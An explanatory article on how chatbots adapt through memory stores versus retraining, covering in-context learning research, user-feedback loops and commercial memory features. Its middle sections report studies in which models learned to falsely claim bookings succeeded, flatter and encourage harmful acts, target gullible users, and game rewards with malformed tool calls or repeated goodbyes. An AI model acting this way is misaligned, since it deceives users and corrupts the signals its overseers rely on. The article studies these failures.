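# Chatbot memory and personalization: how AI systems adapt without changes to their weights

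## How a chatbot changes while its weights stay fixed

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Its core is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and computes how it should continue, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A company trains the network, then serves the same version to many people for weeks or months. Many chatbots still adapt to each user. They bring up facts from earlier conversations, keep to a preferred tone, or leave out a suggestion the user turned down last month. They can do this because the software around the network saves text from past conversations and feeds some of it back in when the user returns.

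Developers call this memory or personalization. It matters for AI safety for two reasons. First, most safety tests examine the network without what a user's history will later add. Second, a system that keeps what pleased its users might drift, as a system retrained on user reactions can. Judging either concern requires knowing which parts of such a system change.

### From a request to a stored note and back

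A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets them, and they stay fixed during ordinary use. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. The context is all the text the model has when it produces a reply: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the software has added.

Suppose a user named Ana asks a chatbot for a week of school lunches, mentioning that she is in a hurry and that her son is allergic to peanuts. The chatbot replies with a menu. Then a procedure called the write rule runs without Ana seeing it. It determines what enters, changes or leaves the memory store, a body of text kept outside the model between conversations. The write rule is often another call to a language model, with an instruction to list lasting facts about the user. Here it adds one line, "Son has a peanut allergy,"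 and leaves out the menu and Ana's remark about being in a hurry.

A month later Ana opens a new conversation and asks for birthday party snacks. She does not mention the allergy. Before the model computes anything, the software searches the store for passages that bear on her request, a step called retrieval. It finds the note and places it in the context next to her question, and the model's reply leaves out the peanut butter cookies. The checkpoint is the same file as a month ago. Had the search missed the note, Ana would have received the reply that a stranger gets. (Products differ a good deal in how they carry out these steps.)

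*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), splits the process a little more finely, into three steps. Formation picks candidate notes from what has just happened. Evolution merges them with the old notes, resolves conflicts and discards what looks useless. Retrieval then selects which notes the model receives. The first two steps make up the write rule. The survey also uses separate symbols for the whole store and the part that retrieval passes to the model. The distinction is useful because a store can hold years of notes while the model receives half a page.

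### Two update equations

Let x_t be the user's message at turn t, y_t the reply, θ the weights and m_t the memory store. The two ways for a chatbot to change then look like this:

| | Memory | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | y_t = f(θ, x_t, m_t) | y_t = f(θ_k, x_t) |
| Update | m_{t+1} = g(m_t, x_t, y_t, feedback) | θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η∇L(θ_k; D_k) |
| What stays constant | θ | the form of f |
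| Whom a change usually reaches | one user or one project | everyone who uses the new checkpoint |

On the left, f includes both retrieval and the model's own computation, and g is the write rule. Feedback can be a correction, a thumbs-up or an error message from a program, and some write rules don't use it. On the right, D_k is the data that the developer trains on after version k, which may include conversations with users. The loss L measures how badly the model does on that data. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a step in the opposite direction, and η is the size of that step. Real training repeats this step many times.

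Putting the left-hand update into the next reply gives

y_{t+1} = f(θ, x_{t+1}, g(m_t, x_t, y_t, feedback)).

The earlier reply y_t is now an input to the later one, though the weights θ have not changed. Retraining also lets y_t influence later replies whenever y_t ends up in the training data D_k. Someone who saw only the messages and replies might be unable to tell whether the chatbot's memory or its weights had been updated. This influence alone does not mean that the system optimizes anything. Ana's write rule, for example, stores a fact about her son whether or not she liked the menu. A loop that pushes behavior toward some measure of success has to meet further conditions, which the next section describes.

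### How fixed weights can learn from examples

In Ana's case the model only had to use a fact in its context. Text in the context can also teach a task. In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by examples or information in its context, with no change to its weights. The change can be large. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, six simple tasks, including naming antonyms, translating words into French and doubling numbers. With no examples the model scored 0.3% on average, usually because it copied the input. With sixteen examples in the context it scored 89.3%. Fine-tuning (further training of the weights) on the same sixteen examples brought the score to between 86.5% and 88.2%, depending on the method.

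*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the tidiest explanation of how a network can pick up a task while its weights stay fixed. It proves that one simplified layer of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can produce exactly the same output as one step of gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard training method in the right-hand column above.

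A small case shows both sides of the equivalence. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y = wx, and two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½[(w·1 − 2)² + (w·2 − 4)²]

Start at w = 0. The errors are −2 and −4, and the loss is 10. To get the gradient, multiply each error by its input and add: (−2)(1) + (−4)(2) = −10. A step of size 0.2 against the gradient gives

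w = 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2,

so the query 3 gets the answer 6. The step size matters here. At 0.1 the weight would have stopped at 1 and the answer would have been 3. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so in their notation the same step has size 0.4.)

Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different places in its context, can do the same task. Each example supplies a key and a value, and the question supplies a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values, each weighted by its score. Standard layers first convert the scores into shares that sum to one, but the linear version in the proof skips this step. In this example, the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the targets 2 and 4, and the query is 3. The scores are 3 and 6, and the weighted sum is 3×2 + 6×4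 = 30. The layer then multiplies this sum by a fixed 0.2 to get 6.

That calculation does not use w. The layer's own weights, which determine what counts as key, value and query and include the factor 0.2, stay the same throughout. They encode a learning procedure whose result depends on the examples in the context, so with (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the layer returns 9.

That proves suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They trained single linear attention layers on a stream of random regression problems, usually with ten examples each, and the resulting weights matched the construction after a correction for scale. The trained layer also tracked gradient descent on inputs outside its training range. Stacks of several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps and behaved like an improved variant of gradient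 descent that transforms the input data along the way. The researchers expected this to explain only part of what happens in larger models.

### Whether language models work this way

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi replied that nobody had shown that real language models learn in context by gradient descent. Von Oswald's layers were trained only on regression problems, so they provide little evidence about a transformer trained on ordinary text. The hand-built weights also look unrealistic, because in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, an open model of the time, more than 99.99% of the entries in certain matrices would have to be zero. In the real model, far fewer are close to zero.

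Their argument from order is harder to rebut. In the example above, the two contributions to the gradient, −2 and −8, add up to −10 in either order, so a gradient step over the whole batch cannot depend on which example comes first. In-context learning does depend on order. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably more than they did after fine-tuning with methods that take the examples a few at a time, where order can matter. The ten most probable next tokens also matched more closely between two in-context runs with reshuffled examples than between either run and a model fine-tuned on the same examples. The researchers concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", which is a fair reading of their evidence, because they tested a very strong version of the claim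 and could not search every part of the network for a hidden learner.

Later work asked a different question: what change of weights would have had the same effect as the context? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an exact answer. In a transformer, the output of attention passes into a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Write a for the attention output at some token without the context, and a_C for the output with it. Then the change

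ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, so the altered network without the context computes just what the original computes with it. The change has rank 1, which means that a single pair of vectors is enough to build it.

In one dimension, it is easy to see how changing a weight can have the same effect as adding context. Suppose a weight W is 2, and a token's input to it is a = 3 without the context and a_C = 4.5 with it. With the context, the output is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without it, raising W to 3 gives the same output, 3 × 3 = 9. The change needed depends on the token. For another token with a = 2 and a_C = 5, W would have to rise to 5 to match the output of 10.

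Dherin and colleagues say that the equivalence is mathematical and that the hardware never carries out the update. They also describe the sequence of updates as a kind of gradient descent, but concede that this description is partly algebra, since any series of additive changes can be written in that form. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to the designs of current open models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. When the patches to the weights were recomputed for every token, with enough numerical care, Gemma 3 and Falcon models produced the same tokens without the prompt as the original models did with it. They add that the existence of a patch does not imply that the model runs a learning algorithm such as gradient descent.

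Reusing one frozen patch across queries has had mixed results. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single patch to many queries at once, and in a one-layer regression model it came close to the effect of the full context. When Skianis and Likas built a fixed rank-1 update from the same formula for their language model, it reached only 13% on the six tasks. Other fixed updates did as well as the examples in context, so the problem lies in how this one was built. As of January 2026, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still listed the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

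We can predict how a chatbot with memory will act without settling much of this dispute. The jump from 0.3% to 89.3% was measured in outputs, so it holds whether the network runs gradient descent, recognizes a task it already knew, or does something nobody has described. A full memory store can change behavior about as much as a round of fine-tuning on the same material, at least on simple tasks.

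The dispute affects predictions about how a chatbot will change. If in-context learning were ordinary gradient descent, the order of the notes in a context would not matter, and optimization theory could be used to predict how a growing store would change the model's behavior. The evidence on order counts against both ideas. The dispute also matters for stores that keep past replies with their ratings. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) proved that attention can combine scored examples in proportion to their scores, much as a basic reinforcement learning method strengthens actions in proportion to reward. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. A store with ratings could therefore, in principle, steer a frozen model toward the kinds of replies that scored well, but no theorem yet guarantees that a commercial model behaves this way.

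### What weight changes can do that context cannot

A model can sometimes use information in its context more flexibly than information it learned in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared context with fine-tuning on identical material in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mainly using Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described invented celebrities, giving each name before its description. When given a description, the fine-tuned model almost never found the name, while the model with the whole dataset in its context almost always did. The advantage of context was smaller on other material and nearly disappeared for categories about which the data contained only one fact. Skianis and Likas saw a related difference when they reworded the prompt as a question and answer. Accuracy stayed at 89% with examples in the context but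 fell to 48% for one of the fine-tuned versions.

Every model has a context window, the most text it can take in at once, and performance often declines well before the window is full. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one task fell by 59% from a baseline of 96% as the input grew, although its score for finding the relevant passage dropped by only 8%. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss to conflicting information rather than length. In tests on five small open models, the loss was 9 to 110 times as large when an input of the same length included one statement that gave a different value for the fact in question.

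The second finding is the bigger problem for a memory store. Suppose Ana's son outgrows his allergy and the write rule adds a line saying so without removing the old one. Both notes are relevant, so retrieval returns both, and they contradict each other. The models in that study had at most 3 billion parameters and the task was a plain lookup, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best current systems. Long contexts can still cause problems for large models, though. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), four flagship models working on long search tasks gave up or returned unsure, wrong answers long before their context windows were full.

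Prompts also have provable limits. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the length of the text prompt grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the answers. Very short prompts do little for long tasks, and very long ones tend to overwhelm the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions of equal length. Earlier proofs that a prompt can make a transformer compute anything computable do not contradict this, because they rely on a transformer built for the purpose. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a model can absorb only a limited amount of new information from a learned prefix to its input, however long the prefix is. None of these theorems gives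 the limit for a particular chatbot, and a store with a few hundred notes may be far below it.

The model must also process stored text again for each reply or keep the intermediate results available. *MemDefrag* (2026) points out that information in the weights adds no work at reply time. Using that information also does not depend on a search finding the right passage.

Deletion shows the difference between the two most clearly. If Ana erases the note about peanuts, the change in behavior that it caused disappears too. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) specifies when deletion works this way. A transformer keeps a cache of intermediate results for text that it has already processed, and the entries after a deleted passage contain some of that passage's content. Hiding the passage is therefore not enough. The software has to rebuild the cache from the remaining text, and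 then no trace is left. Traces can also remain in the store itself. If the write rule produced a summary of Ana's family while the note was there, the summary may still include the allergy after the note is deleted.

Weights contain no separate entry for each learned fact that a developer could delete. Chlon and Huang write that fine-tuning stores what it learns in the bits that already hold the model, without adding new space. A developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but this discards everything learned since. Memory outside the weights is easier to read, correct and remove, advantages that the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) also lists. However, the chatbot returns to its default behavior if that memory is cleared or a session starts without it.

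The last limit is the model's existing ability, because context can only draw on what the weights already support. Doubling numbers, the rule in the worked example above, was one of Skianis and Likas's six tasks. With sixteen examples, their small model scored 80.6% when the examples were in the context and 99.8% after full fine-tuning on them. (On adding seven, the order reversed, with 83.9% in context and 67.4% after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is not reliably better with so few examples.) *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a clearer case from a controlled setting. Its models had been trained on facts about a set of subjects, but they could not work out from examples in the context which kind of fact a question called for. They could do so only after their weights were fine-tuned on such sequences for some of the subjects, and the skill then carried over to subjects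 left out of the fine-tuning.

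## The loop that retraining on user reactions creates

Chatbot developers can record user reactions such as thumbs-up clicks, heart emojis, angry follow-up messages, and return visits the next day. Some developers also train on these reactions using reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Users then react to the updated model's replies, producing the next batch of reactions.

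Retraining on user reactions often helps, since a thumbs-down usually marks a real mistake. But ratings can rise either because the replies have improved or because the replies have influenced the users who rate them. Researchers studied this influence in recommender systems, which select articles or videos for users, before they studied it in chatbots.

### How a learner can come to change its own inputs

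Suppose a news site rates its recommender by how accurately it predicts which articles people will click. The rating rises if the recommender gets better at predicting, but also if the audience becomes more predictable, for example because a run of inflammatory articles has driven moderate readers away. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behavior. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision warning system makes collisions rarer and so alters its own future data in the way its designers want.

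They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve performance. They call it hidden if the learner would not pick up that behavior more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training, and revealed if it would. Ordinary training tends to hide the incentive to change the audience. Each update depends on the error on the current examples, so the learner gets no credit for making next week's examples easier.

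To find out when a learner responds to this incentive, the researchers built very small test environments. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step instead of varying with variance σ². A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and takes σ² off the error at the next step. The worse prediction therefore reduces the total expected error over the two steps whenever σ² is larger than 0.25. A learner trained with ordinary gradient descent kept predicting values near zero, as intended.

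The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. If the agent cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to value only the current round, so it should always defect. With ordinary training, the agent again behaved as intended.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, but left the loss and the rewards unchanged. With large populations and frequent comparisons, learners now often made the bad prediction or cooperated with their future selves. A learner that happened to have arranged easy conditions for itself scored well in the comparison, so the procedure copied it. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, can also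 reveal the incentive. It led to mostly cooperative play in 10 of 30 runs without a population, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation and good rewards turn up together in its data.

A chatbot developer who tests several candidate models on users and releases the one they like best also adds an outer round of selection. This selection could reveal the same incentive if each trial lasted long enough for a candidate to change the users who then rate it.

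Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. In the small tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior nearly to the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations. It did little in their larger simulation, a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article raised their interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and its interests shift faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Because the researchers wrote the effects on readers into the simulation, it doesn't measure how strongly real news feeds change people, but it does show that a change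 in the training procedure can amplify whatever effect exists, even if the measure of success stays the same.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this loop with a language model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and put it in four situations. It counseled people tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised people unsure about trying something risky, and answered political questions.

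A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the weights with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from single replies labeled good or bad, while many other methods need a choice between two replies to the same message. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

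Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant's users could not see the tool's error messages, and the model began to report bookings that it had not made. In the counseling conversations, the model encouraged whatever the user was tempted to do. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, asked whether she could sell medication from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. Gemma 2, another model family, changed in the same way at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

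Few real people would reward that advice, so the researchers cut the share of counseling users who did to 2%. For each user, the context included a short profile, headed "AI Memory", that listed personal history and character traits. For the 2%, the traits implied that the user was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model gave those users harmful encouragement and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

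The model could also learn to target users through a cue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half the users rewarded bad advice, the profiles differed only in favorite color, red for those users and blue for the rest. The model learned this distinction faster than it had learned to use the gullible traits. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the model had to tell users apart during the conversation and did so less reliably, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who would reward it and 20% of conversations with the others.

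Two attempts to prevent this fell short. The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harm in the counseling conversations, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They also used GPT-4o-mini to screen out harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of the screen: a plain instruction, a list of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Screening often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The screening model could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors as a form of deception.

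Public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) mostly did not detect the change. The model that targeted the 2% scored the same as the original model.

In the simulation, the booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting users became happier after they took the harmful action. Because these conditions are artificial, Williams and colleagues can't say how often such behavior would arise in a released chatbot. Their result on targeting assumes only that a small group of users rewards harmful validation and that something in the context identifies them. A memory store could supply that information. The simulated users kept the same dispositions across training rounds, so the model learned what pleased them without lastingly changing their tastes, unlike in the news simulation.

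### What happened with real users

Engineers at Meta then trained on the heart emoji that members of the public could attach to its chatbot's replies (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). About one reply in a thousand received a heart. The engineers used a million logged examples to build a reward model, a network that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. They used its predictions alongside two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, and compared versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. The heart rates in the table come from a live A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, and the helpfulness scores come from a reward model.

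| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column reflects people's tendency to leave a heart when they are ending a conversation. In the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score in a way its developers did not intend. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where empty warmth might harm users most. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people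 seldom send a heart after a refusal.

Han and colleagues measured one pass around the loop, in which logged user reactions are used to train a new model and users then react to that model. They judged that the moderate weight struck a healthy balance.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal, and the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The evaluations before release had looked good, and users in the A/B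 test liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Because the update changed several things at once, it is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed. OpenAI also reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

The loop has since become much faster in at least one product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions as they work and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to hack its reward. The developers had been discarding examples with malformed tool calls, so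 it learned to produce a malformed call on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The developers noticed both behaviors and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. That is plausible for code, where users soon notice if the work wasn't done. It is much less convincing for flattery, because the users best placed to report it enjoy it. OpenAI's A/B test had good results for much the same reason.

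### Four conditions for the loop

The simulations and the products have a common structure, which we can break into four conditions.

1. The system's outputs affect the user or the surroundings.
2. That effect returns to the system as input.
3. A selection signal favors some behaviors. A selection signal is anything that makes some behaviors more likely to be kept than others, such as approval, engagement or task success.
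4. The favored change persists, so that it influences later outputs.

Meta's experiment meets all four conditions. A user sends a heart in response to a warm reply, the heart enters the training data, training with the reward model makes similar replies more likely, and the change persists in the new weights. Ana's allergy note fails the second and third conditions because it came from her own message, not from her reaction to the menu.

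The first condition covers effects that range from earning a click, to changing what people use the system for, to changing what they want. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can shift the tasks that users attempt, both within a conversation and from one conversation to the next. Laboratories often forecast a candidate model's performance by running it on recorded conversations, but those contain the tasks people brought to an older model, so the forecasts can miss such shifts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) is a theoretical study of the deepest effect, in which outputs shape users' preferences, the preferences determine which outputs survive, and the surviving outputs train the next model. A system can satisfy all four conditions by exploiting tastes that never change, so the claim that it shapes its users requires evidence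 that their tastes or habits changed too.

None of the conditions requires a change to the model's weights. The fourth requires only that something carry the change forward, and a file of notes can do that. Even a single long context can be enough. For example, in-context reward hacking occurs when a model with fixed weights uses feedback in its context to pursue a measured goal and causes harmful side effects.

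### A toy memory with frozen weights

Such a loop could run through a memory store. Suppose a chatbot can answer in a candid style or a flattering one, and its store starts with one note for each. Before every reply, the software draws a note at random, and the model writes in that note's style. If the user approves, the software adds another note of the same style. Users approve of 50% of candid replies and 70% of flattering ones. The weights never change, and no part of the software compares the two styles.

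Let c be the number of candid notes and f the number of flattering ones. On average, one reply adds

0.5 × c/(c + f) candid notes and 0.7 × f/(c + f) flattering notes.

As a proportion of their current number, then, candid notes grow 5/7 as fast as flattering notes. Treating this average growth as if it were smooth, and starting from one note each, gives

c = f^(5/7).

When f = 2⁷ = 128, c = 2⁵ = 32, so flattering notes make up 80% of the 160 notes. Dividing the number of notes added of each kind by its approval rate gives the total number of replies, 31/0.5 + 127/0.7, or about 243.

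| Flattering notes | Candid notes | Share flattering | Replies so far | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 128 | 32 | 80% | about 240 | 66% |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 94% | about 25,000 | 69% |

A developer who watched only the last column would see a product that keeps improving.

The smooth curve leaves out luck, which matters a good deal while the store is small. In roughly one run in six, candid notes would still be in the majority after 240 replies. The long-run outcome is certain, though. May and Flournoy (2009), in *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, studied the same process as a way to run clinical trials. An experimenter draws a colored ball from an urn, gives the next patient the matching treatment, and returns the ball with extra balls of the same color, adding more the better the patient responds.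 With probability one, the share of the better treatment approaches 100%. The number of patients on the worse treatment keeps growing, but only in proportion to the total raised to a power, which is the ratio of the lower average reward to the higher. In the toy memory that ratio is again 5/7. The candid share therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/7), where n is the number of replies, and halving it takes about eleven times as many replies.

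In a trial this helps, because more patients get the treatment that works. The same mathematics applies to the chatbot, but users' approval is a poorer measure of good advice than patients' recovery is of effective treatment.

The toy model assumes higher approval rates than Meta saw, where users gave a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. If candid replies earned a heart 0.1% of the time and flattering ones 0.14%, the ratio of the two rates would still be 5/7, but reaching the 80% share would take about 120,000 replies, and no individual writes that much to a chatbot. A developer who retrains can pool reactions from millions of people. Meta's test had a million prompts for each version, enough to detect a difference between 0.1% and 0.128%. A memory store that serves one person would need much more frequent signs of approval to drift toward flattery this way, for example through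 a write rule that infers approval from the tone of every message. A store shared by a whole company would need fewer signs from each person.

### Selection and drift

If the software instead records every reply, whether or not the user approves, flattering notes no longer have an advantage. Their share averages 50% across many runs, but each run settles at its own value. This is Pólya's urn, a classic process in which each draw adds one more ball of the color drawn. If the first few draws happen to be flattering, flattering notes become more common, and later draws are more likely to be flattering too. As the store grows, each new note changes the share less, so the share settles. May and Flournoy give the distribution of its final value. If the store starts with one note of each style, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

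The first version of the toy example illustrates selection, and the second illustrates drift. In both, past outputs feed back into later ones, and a user might end up with a chatbot that flatters nearly all the time. Under selection, approval rates determine the direction of change, so the chatbots of a thousand separate users would mostly shift the same way. Under drift, the direction is random, so as many users would end up with a mostly candid chatbot as with a mostly flattering one. Drift fails the third condition because no signal favors either style.

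A write rule that uses feedback produces only drift, not selection, unless users approve of one style more often than the other. If users approved of 60% of replies in either style, the software would still store only approved replies, but the final share would be random again. *A Central Limit Theorem, and related results* (2008) proves for a wide class of these urns that, when the average rewards are equal, no single final share has a positive probability.

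With a larger starting store of ten notes of each style, drift becomes mild, and the share settles between 30% and 70% in more than nine runs out of ten. Selection slows down but still moves the flattering share toward 100%, which now takes about 2,400 replies to reach 80%.

Models also drift when they are retrained on text that earlier versions wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a relatively small amount of real data stabilizes this process. In the simplest case, a fixed fraction λ of each new training set is real and the rest comes from the previous model. If the model fits its training data exactly, the gap between its output and the real data is multiplied by 1 − λ every round. With λ at 10%, about 12% of the original gap is left after twenty rounds. The real data keeps correcting the model because each round includes a fresh supply, whereas the starting notes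 in the toy memory make up a shrinking share of the store.

One user's store is weak evidence for either drift or selection. Drift alone produces a final flattering share above 80% in one run out of five, so a chatbot may have come to flatter one person by chance. Evidence of selection would have to come from many users whose stores moved in the same direction, or from an experiment that changes which replies users approve of and then checks whether the notes change to match.

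## Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

By late 2026, the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all write notes about their users and can search past conversations. The notes are mostly facts and preferences, such as a job, a diet or a wish for short answers, whereas the toy memory stored examples of a style that the user had approved. Whether such notes can still close the loop depends on details that differ between the products and have changed several times since 2024.

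### ChatGPT

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's current memory system "improved memory". It keeps a broad summary of the user and updates it continually. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions the user writes.

A background process writes the summary. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current version in June 2026, describes how this process combines information from many conversations, so the user doesn't have to ask for a note. The process also revises notes as time passes. A note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026 once the trip is over. Similarly, if Ana mentions in a chat that her son has outgrown his allergy, the process should rewrite her outdated note instead of adding a second one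 that contradicts it.

ChatGPT searches a user's history for personal context only when that context is likely to improve the answer. It can also use the context to word a web search, for example by adding the user's diet to a search for restaurants.

A user can read the summary and type corrections. The "Don't mention this again" option makes a topic come up less often but leaves the original text in place. Under some replies, ChatGPT lists the chats, files or emails that contributed, and the user may be able to mark each source as relevant or not relevant. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit things the system uses and that the list may omit some of what shaped a reply. Deleting a fact can take several steps because it may be stored in the summary, a saved memory, a chat, a file and a connected app.

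The older design, which users can still choose where OpenAI offers it, is a list of separate items, called saved memories, that the model writes during a conversation. OpenAI dates their launch to April 2024, while The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out enhanced memory for ChatGPT* dates the feature to February 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI also let the model refer to past chats, using the first version of dreaming, but only as a supplement to the list. The 2026 version can replace the list. It also takes about a fifth of the computing power to serve to free users, which is why OpenAI began offering it to them.

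Outsiders know most about what the older write rule saved, because users can request their own data and donate it to researchers. OpenAI describes saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers and found a much looser rule. Only 4% of the entries followed a message with an explicit request, which the researchers detected by searching for words such as "remember" and "save." That search would miss requests worded differently, but probably not enough of them to change the finding. In conversations that produced at least one entry, about one message in eleven triggered a write.

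About 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had said. Many went beyond facts like Ana's, and about half contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failing at major career decisions. For 35% of the volunteers, the memories included health information, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o did the labeling. On a sample of the entries, it agreed with human annotators about personal data 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

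### Claude

Claude's memory is a set of short files, one per topic, that the model writes during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* also describes the earlier design, in which software summarized a user's chats once a day and added the summary to every new conversation outside a project. By late August 2026, Anthropic had moved most users to the topic files, and only some Enterprise customers still had the daily summary.

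Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their past chats. The search appears as a step in the conversation, with links to the original chats. This feature is older than the notes. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison found that Claude's recall consisted of two tools, one for searching conversations by content and one for fetching recent ones, with no summaries. Notes reached all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*.

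Projects group conversations about one piece of work, and each project has its own memory. A search inside a project covers only that project. When a user drafts a contract in one project, the context therefore doesn't include what they said while planning a wedding in another.

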